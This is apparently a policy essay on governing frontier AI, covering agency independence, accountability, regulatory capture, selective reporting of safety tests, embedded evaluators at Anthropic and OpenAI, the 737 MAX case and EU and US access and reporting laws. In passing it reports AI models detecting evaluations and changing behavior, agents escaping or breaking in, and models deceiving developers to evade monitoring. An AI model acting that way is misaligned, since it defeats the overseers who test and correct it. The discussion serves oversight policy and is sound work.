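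Legislatures routinely delegate value judgments, so the claim that these judgments belong to elected representatives is too strong as it stands. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), by a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives several American examples, including the law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety." Regulators also publish numerical limits. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Few people think aviation officials usurped Congress by choosing that number, probably because nearly everyone shares the aim and Congress could change the figure.

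A more defensible version of the objection is that elected representatives should make the largest value judgments or knowingly approve them. This version applies much more to an agency that picks its own level of acceptable risk than to one that applies a level the legislature has set. It still applies somewhat to the second kind of agency, because its officials must decide which way to err when the evidence is weak.

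### Tucker's conditions

Tucker has worked out in detail when a democracy may give power to people it can't vote out. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), he argues that expertise isn't enough, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The best reason to insulate them is a commitment problem, but most of government has commitment problems, so he adds further conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list.

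Tucker wrote mainly about central banks and financial regulators. For frontier AI, his four main conditions give roughly these results:

| Condition | Approving or refusing a release | Halting a model in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal that outsiders can monitor | Not met yet | Partly met |
| Settled public preferences | Not met | Partly met |
| A real commitment problem | Met for costly precautions | Weak for ordering a halt, stronger for restraining one |
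| No major choices about distribution or values | Depends on the statute | Met if the halt is short |

**A clear goal.** Tucker writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all." Frontier safety has no equivalent of the inflation figure that central banks target. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure two of the four dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. A release decision has to cover those too. When officials order an emergency halt, they can often point to a particular attack or breach, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge whether the halt was justified.

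Tucker suggests that politicians approve how resilient the financial system must be. Similarly, a legislature could specify how long a team of skilled attackers must try and fail to break a model's safeguards before the model can be released. Outsiders could monitor whether the standard was met, though it would cover only misuse.

**Settled preferences.** Tucker says nobody campaigns for high inflation, whereas environmental policy divides the public. Nobody wants an AI catastrophe either, but politicians disagree about whether one is possible, so an insulated agency would have no shared preference to protect. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence. Eleven days later, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what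 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Emergency powers have somewhat broader support, since the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both had sponsors from each party when introduced.

Release decisions pose a **commitment problem** when the precautions at stake are expensive and must be taken during training. The case for insulating decisions to halt models from politics is weaker, because the June directive shows that politicians are willing to order halts. But governments also need to credibly promise that they won't halt models without good reason. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that hospitals, banks and universities building on frontier models now know that officials can cut off a supplier without published criteria. Some may decide not to build on those models. An insulated body with fixed criteria could reassure them.

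**The agency should make no major choices about distribution or values.** Refusing one company's model helps its rivals, and deciding who gets limited access to a model affects even more people. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organizations with access under the US government's informal process, which has no published eligibility criteria, and calls this industrial policy without accountability. A legislature could leave the agency far fewer of these choices by setting the eligibility criteria and the acceptable level of risk itself.

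Read strictly, this condition would disqualify central banks too. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, argues that raising interest rates sacrifices jobs to keep prices stable and moves wealth from labor to capital. The condition therefore has to be a matter of degree. A halt of a few days changes little, but legislators should decide whether to permanently ban a whole class of models.

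Tucker also requires tools that people confidently expect to work, and nobody can yet promise that AI safeguards will. Legislators can fix some of these failures with a better statute, but they can't legislate an end to the public's disagreement. Where a field can't meet his conditions, Tucker would leave it under political control. Congress could follow his reasoning by insulating from politics only the decisions about a few dangers that almost everyone fears, such as help with biological weapons, and keeping the rest with a cabinet department.

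### Before, during and after a decision

Officials can be held accountable even if voters can't remove them. In Tucker's scheme, the agency answers to the legislature for how it uses its powers, and legislators answer to voters for creating and keeping the agency. Legislators therefore have to understand the powers they delegate well enough to explain them.

An agency's mandate and its consultations make it accountable before it decides. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that the people affected by a draft rule often have local knowledge the agency lacks. For a frontier model, these people might include security researchers or a hospital that depends on an older version.

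The agency can publish its reasons and record its votes when it decides. Caputo explains that judges who can't assess a safeguard can still check whether officials considered the evidence and gave their real reasons, instead of inventing better ones later. Tucker wants a committee whose members each have one vote, because open disagreement shows legislators where to ask questions. A single director, such as the under secretary in FRONTIER's July text, leaves no record of dissent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording who made a decision, and any challenge to it, before anyone acts on it. The paper addresses AI companies as well as governments, but a regulator could adopt the same rule.

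After an agency makes a decision, it can face hearings, audits and court review. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can have consequences. A congressional hearing provides only answerability unless Congress is prepared to change the law or the agency's budget, but courts can do more. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation and letting them appeal to another government authority.

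Reviewers should ask whether a decision was reasonable when officials made it, not only how it turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. If Congress judges a safety official only by accidents, the official can protect their record in the same way, by refusing every difficult model.

### When the evidence is secret

A full account of why a model failed a biological weapons test might help someone make a weapon, so some secrecy is unavoidable. But legislators can't openly debate a classified threshold, and an agency can't publish reasons that depend on one. A court or committee that later reviews the decision can't tell whether it was sound without seeing the evidence.

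Bank supervision has long had an accountability problem. Supervisors insisted that they couldn't publish the state of individual banks, so legislators couldn't properly oversee the supervisors until a bank failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values.

The US government's review of frontier models has become similarly secretive. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House also has an unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, and only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would know its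 details (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). A columnist at Semafor suspected that the government had little to hide because it had barely worked out how to evaluate the models. Outsiders cannot check whether he was right, which is a good reason to dislike the arrangement.

The government could safely publish a good deal about its reviews. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, which stated the key lengths that triggered them while officials' methods of assessment stayed classified. An AI agency could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, how long a review can last and the possible outcomes. It could also report each year how many models it reviewed and what it decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence.

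Tucker accepts delayed publication when early disclosure would do damage. Delay works for a jailbreak, which can be disclosed once the developer has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. Legislators, judges or an inspector general with security clearances would have to examine that kind of evidence in private, and voters would have to trust their conclusions.

### Benefits and harms outside the mandate

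A body that considers only safety would ignore the medical value of a model it refused to approve and the advantage a rival country might gain. It would also ignore harms outside its mandate, such as discrimination and job loss. Supporters of a narrow mandate reply that other institutions can weigh these things.

This is a good reply for harms that other institutions can deal with after a release. A court can hear a discrimination claim against an employer that used an approved model, and Congress can pay to retrain workers. Job loss is a harder case because US regulators don't generally hold back products for replacing workers, but that is also true of other technologies.

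The reply fails if the law creating the safety body also prevents the other institutions from acting. OpenAI's blueprint limits "safety" to catastrophic dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this limit defensible but also convenient for developers, because most existing AI regulation concerns privacy, discrimination and fraud. The blueprint would override state laws covering "the same frontier safety risks" but does not define the phrase. If courts read it broadly, states could lose protections that the federal body has no power to replace. Congress could prevent this by listing the areas of law that states keep.

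The benefits lost when the agency refuses a model are a more serious difficulty. Other institutions can restrict the use of a model the agency approves, but they can't release one it refuses, even if a health department wants it for drug research. The benefits therefore have to be considered either when the legislature sets the acceptable level of risk or in a later decision to override the agency. The same goes for competition with China. Security officials can argue for a looser standard while legislators are writing it, but if they could make that argument about every model, the agency would no longer have a narrow mandate.

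### Critics on the left and right

Morris wrote the article in response to the Australian government's failed attempt to abolish its own power to overrule the central bank. Morris argues that when a law puts a policy out of voters' reach, one should ask whom it protects. A bill of rights restrains the majority to protect vulnerable minorities, but in Morris's view an independent central bank can restrain it to protect finance, which already has plenty of influence. Morris would keep some independence but give the elected government the final say.

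Whom an AI agency protects depends on how strict its standard is. A strict standard restrains some of the world's richest companies on behalf of people with no say in what those companies build, while a weak one, drafted with the industry's help, protects the companies from voters. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuse AI labs and safety organizations of taking over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. An agency that recruited from those organizations and set its own standard would make this worse.

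Critics on the right often start from public-choice economics, which treats officials as people with interests of their own. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) again worries that professions threatened by AI would put pressure on its regulator. He adds that because a central regulator is a monopoly, these professions would need to persuade only one body to hold back competing products, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He was a fellow at Fathom, Freedman's organization, and his paper proposes competing private regulators.

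A tightly drafted statute would address much of this, as it would his earlier story about mandate drift, because an agency that may consider only catastrophic harm has little to offer a lawyers' association. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, raises a different concern, that a shortage of approved assessors would keep new companies out. It gives FRONTIER's sponsors some credit for requiring Congress's auditors to examine the assessor market every year.

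Both Morris and Ball want elected politicians to make the big choices. Their case is most persuasive when those politicians act in public, which the administration did not do in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the directive against Anthropic as a secret letter, sent without warning, that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions amounted to a licensing regime, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

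Voters can't judge a decision if they don't know the grounds for it. They also get a single vote on everything a president has done, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. Still, political control produced some accountability afterward. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, and within weeks the controls were gone and a House committee was asking questions. Commissioners with protected terms might have felt less pressure to back down. But if they had also kept their criteria secret, the public would have known just as little and had even less chance of replacing them.

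## How dependence on developers for data and access weakens a body

A developer's secrecy can leave an agency unable to judge the developer's decisions. The developer trained the model, ran most of the tests and employs the people who understand the results, so even commissioners with long terms and a secure budget have to base their decisions on what it tells them.

When a body depends on a developer for information about the models it judges, the developer can choose what the body sees, stop cooperating after an unwelcome finding, and limit what the body publishes. The developer can also shape how officials understand the problem, since they learn much of the subject from the developer's staff. None of this requires bribery, and some of it may be unintentional.

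### Models of capture

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published the standard formal model of capture in 1991. It has three parties: Congress, an agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress doesn't. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can pass on or hide but can't fake. If Congress never learns that costs are low, it lets the firm charge too much. A low-cost firm will therefore pay the agency to hide the proof, up to the amount the firm stands to gain.

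The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a developer gains G if the agency hides a bad result. The developer can't hand an official cash, and indirect favors such as later jobs are worth less to the official than the developer spends on them, so it has to spend k to give the official 1 in value. The most it can offer is worth G/k to the official. Congress can respond by rewarding officials at least that much for each bad result they report, or by reducing G. If G is 10 and k is 2, the reward has to be worth 5. If Congress first confined new models to a small group of customers, hiding a result might gain the developer only 4, and a reward of 2 would be enough. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture makes it worth reducing the stakes, even though this makes regulation less efficient in other ways.

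In their model, no one has a reason to buy the agency's silence until the agency has learned something. A developer that controls the agency's information can act earlier and more cheaply by withholding it.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty examined this kind of dependence, mainly in finance, in "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture" (2013). In a complex field, officials find it hard to learn much except from the firms they regulate. Policy then moves towards what the firms want, even if every official is honest. A legislature that foresees this may prefer no regulation to an agency that can't judge for itself. Metcalf's "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) raises the problem of capture for AI safety rules. By McCarty's reasoning, the problem should be severe in frontier AI, because a handful of companies employ most of the people who have ever trained a frontier model.

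### Showing the best of five tests

Suppose one model in five is dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain safety test 30 percent of the time, and a safe one passes 90 percent of the time. If the agency sees one randomly chosen run and the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and shows only the best result. A dangerous model has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, of passing at least once. A safe model almost always does. The pass therefore lowers the probability of danger only to about 17 percent:

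(0.2 × 0.83) / (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

An agency that doesn't know about the other runs still puts the chance of danger at 8 percent. If its cutoff is 10 percent, as in the earlier example about the burden of proof, it will approve a model it should have refused. If 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, an agency that approves every model with a pass would let through 6 of the dangerous ones if it saw a random run of each, and about 17 if it saw the best of five.

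Some models are also much more likely to be dangerous than the average. A model that failed four times and passed once has a more than 99 percent probability of being dangerous, but the agency sees only the pass and still puts the probability at 8 percent.

These figures treat the runs as independent. If a model fails for the same reason every time, repeating the test helps the developer less. Even an honest developer can produce the effect if its engineers look for a fault in the test setup whenever a model fails, fix something and rerun the test, but never check the setup after a pass.

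A developer can also choose which version of a model outsiders test. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the testers wrote that to judge the model reliably they would need the final version and the chance to train it further themselves.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, sellers with good products will reveal everything. An agency could counter selective reporting in the same way, by assuming that a single reported pass is the best of five results and refusing the model. A developer with a safe model would then want to show all five. The probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent with five passes and about 2 percent with four, and a safe model gets at least four passes 92 percent of the time.

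Requiring a developer to disclose every evaluation run works only if the developer can prove how many runs there were and the agency can refuse the model when it can't. A testing office that relies on voluntary access doesn't have that power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, so even an agency that sees every run may get misleading results.

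### Losing access after a finding

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has to consider what it could lose by publishing a critical report. Suppose that what it learns from a year of access is worth 1 to the public, and that it values each later year at 90 percent of the one before. Future access is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or 9 in total. If publishing a finding raises the chance of permanently losing access by one third, the expected loss is 3. Even an evaluator that cares only about informing the public would then withhold any finding worth less than 3.

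The developer never has to make a threat in this example. Better access also makes the problem worse, because the evaluator has more access to lose.

METR, the evaluator with the closest ties to the frontier developers, has had a different experience. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews companies' accounts of their risks. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly said that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the section's use of a small staff survey. In August Anthropic gave METR more internal data than METR had ever had.

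That is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to show that it welcomed scrutiny. A developer under more financial pressure, or a less respected evaluator, might behave differently. Outsiders also can't count the findings that evaluators chose not to publish.

METR is unusually well placed to survive a break with a developer. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it also relies on the companies for access to models and free use of them, neither of which money can replace.

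### Who can redact, delay or end access

In November 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation under their voluntary agreements, which covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes found jailbreaks could extract answers the model should have withheld. Anthropic thanked the institutes for the evaluation, but this finding was easy to accept because researchers already knew other models had the same weakness.

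A developer can end either arrangement by declining to supply its next model. Officials can withhold results too, as the US government did when it told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026.

Since the autumn, developers have also let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Before settling the terms, both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

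Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. Since October, six METR employees have had offices and computers at the company and can see roughly what its own risk assessment teams see. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the contents. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work separately from METR's other staff. Those staff can't see what the six find, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

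Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand those rights later, so the company under review decides which reviewers get more freedom.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and publish its findings, but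 it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo has published its terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication.

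| Arrangement | Who can cut material | Who can delay or block publication | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing | Officials decide what to publish | Officials | The developer declines to supply a model |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Anthropic has no veto | No law requires Anthropic to continue |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, whose approval it needs | No law requires Anthropic to continue |
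| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential material | OpenAI can request a delay | After four months, unless OpenAI renews it |

Critics think OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

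The developers also chose all these evaluators, so an official body that depended on the evaluators' reports would be choosing among sources the developers had picked.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what an outsider can learn and then tell the public. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, separately from the embedded team's work. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the development of their successors. A large speedup could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

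According to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information altogether.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration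 to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The most dramatic numbers came from informal Slack polls, in which employees using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real improvement. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as more data arrived.

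Including the unreleased models changed the result. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's published models, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could plausibly argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data from inside the company made that argument hard to defend. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, so a regulator working from public documents would have underestimated it.

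METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included a detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions match his own.

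METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the main evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening on uncutnews.ch. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

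The redactions therefore left the conclusion in place but removed much of the argument for it. This loss is serious because the range is so wide. Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress in about nine months at 1.3 times the old pace, and in four months at 3 times. An outside expert who suspects that METR put the middle of the range too high or too low has little evidence to check it against. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the redacted data, so letting more experts see it might have helped.

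Earlier redactions had mattered less. Lucas Sato of METR said at the time that the cuts to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had no effect on its conclusions or tone. That October, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance. A company can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and the staff survey.

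The November report did have influence. The day METR published it, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, and METR could not have made Anthropic slow down.

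### Learning the subject from the developer

A body can receive accurate data and still see the problem as the developer does. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in a 2013 essay on the financial crisis. In his account, regulators may adopt an industry's views without being offered anything in return, because they identify with its people, admire their status or meet them more often than they meet other groups.

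Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to a developer's influence. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. That should produce franker conversations and better data, but it also means the evaluators spend their days with clever, friendly people, most of whom are convinced that their company is the responsible one.

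The developer also influences which questions are asked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. Following this pattern, Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect reasoning aimed at subversion. These claims are important, and Apollo may well find some of them false, but none concerns how much risk is acceptable or whether OpenAI should be training the model at all.

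An assessor can get a view of a problem other than the developer's by talking to employees who disagree with the developer. Von Arx told NPR that such people "help you find your blind spots". But if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with a complaint about management might not want management to arrange the meeting.

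### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a single faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft as safe.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do it all. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded reported undue pressure.

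A House committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Certification assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The FAA did not learn of the test until after the crashes, so it had in effect received a selected set of results.

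Boeing also influenced how the FAA understood the system. Notes from a 2013 company meeting show that Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as a new one might mean more certification work and pilot training. Engineers later extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power over the aircraft. FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about these changes and agreed that the manual could leave MCAS out. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

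Legal authority does little for an agency that doesn't know which documents to request. The FAA misunderstood the system on Boeing's aircraft even though it could demand documents and refuse approval. Boeing also couldn't punish the agency by withdrawing access, because it needed a certificate to sell the aircraft.

Better information would not have been enough, though. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials knew enough by then to ground the aircraft, but they chose to remind pilots how to respond and let it fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

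US airlines had very few passenger deaths in the decade before the 737 MAX crashes, while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the checking delegated by the FAA. Delegation seems fairly safe for wings and engines that regulators have understood for decades, but it failed on new software whose importance the FAA hadn't grasped. Most of what matters in a frontier model is new in this way, and often even the developer doesn't understand it well.

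### What cooperation provides

An agency can force a company to hand over documents, but it is harder to force the company's best people to explain them. METR believes that the two employees it worked with most closely were Anthropic's leading experts on measuring AI's effect on research. They met with METR often, collected data and commented on drafts. If the process had started with a subpoena, lawyers would have handled more of those conversations, and METR might never have learned the details that changed its mind.

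OpenAI gives another example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which helped CAISI understand how the system was built. CAISI's team later found two new security flaws. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and took control of the system in about half of its attempts. An attacker with that control could have impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. The case shows that a small government team with good access can find dangerous faults that the developer has missed. But OpenAI chose to publish it, so it isn't evidence of how the company would treat a finding that threatened a launch.

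Aviation has a successful system of voluntary disclosure. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which passes on the lessons without the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Many people who reported mistakes would have stayed silent if reporting had exposed them to punishment.

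But voluntary arrangements have their own selection problem. Careful developers have less to fear from visitors and are more likely to invite them, so an agency may learn most about the companies that least need oversight. An agency can also have the power to compel access and still receive voluntary cooperation. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as its model for embedded evaluators, get a great deal of informal help from banks that know the examiners could insist on it.

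The argument for secrecy is strong for some of what METR saw. If the hidden evidence shows which methods speed up research most, publishing it could help less careful developers catch up and would increase the risk METR was studying. McCandlish's reasoning supports withholding such evidence from the public and rival companies, but it gives Anthropic much less reason to withhold it from a regulator with a legal duty to keep it confidential.

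Such a regulator would still have to prevent leaks. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR now has assignments inside OpenAI too. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency that held the training secrets of every frontier developer would attract attackers far more.

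## Powers and resources that reduce the dependence

A developer can end METR's work by not renewing its access, but it can't refuse access to a regulator with a legal right of entry. Such a regulator may still lack the people, computers or money to use that right effectively.

### Access under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to give it information or access to a model. Before then it had to rely on persuasion, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos.

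Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information. *Article 92* also lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself if that information isn't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, so that the developer doesn't learn the questions and train its next model to answer them.

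On paper, this removes most of a developer's control over what an evaluator sees. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contract an expert has had with any developer in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have such agreements. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify them, but a strict reading would exclude many of the people who know the work best.

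The Commission has begun with requests for information, sending the first in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins by AI agents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On November 6 officials sent both companies more questions. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

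The slow pace is partly deliberate. The AI Office describes technical talks with developers as a "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Starting with talks preserves some of the frankness of voluntary cooperation. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

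However, the Act may not cover models still in testing, because it exempts research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission would have to wait for an escape before it could examine the precautions meant to prevent one.

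### American reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025).

California's law also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the developer writes the assessment, and the law gives the state no right to test the model.

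The definition of an incident is also narrow. In Mayer Brown's (2025) list, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, met neither standard.

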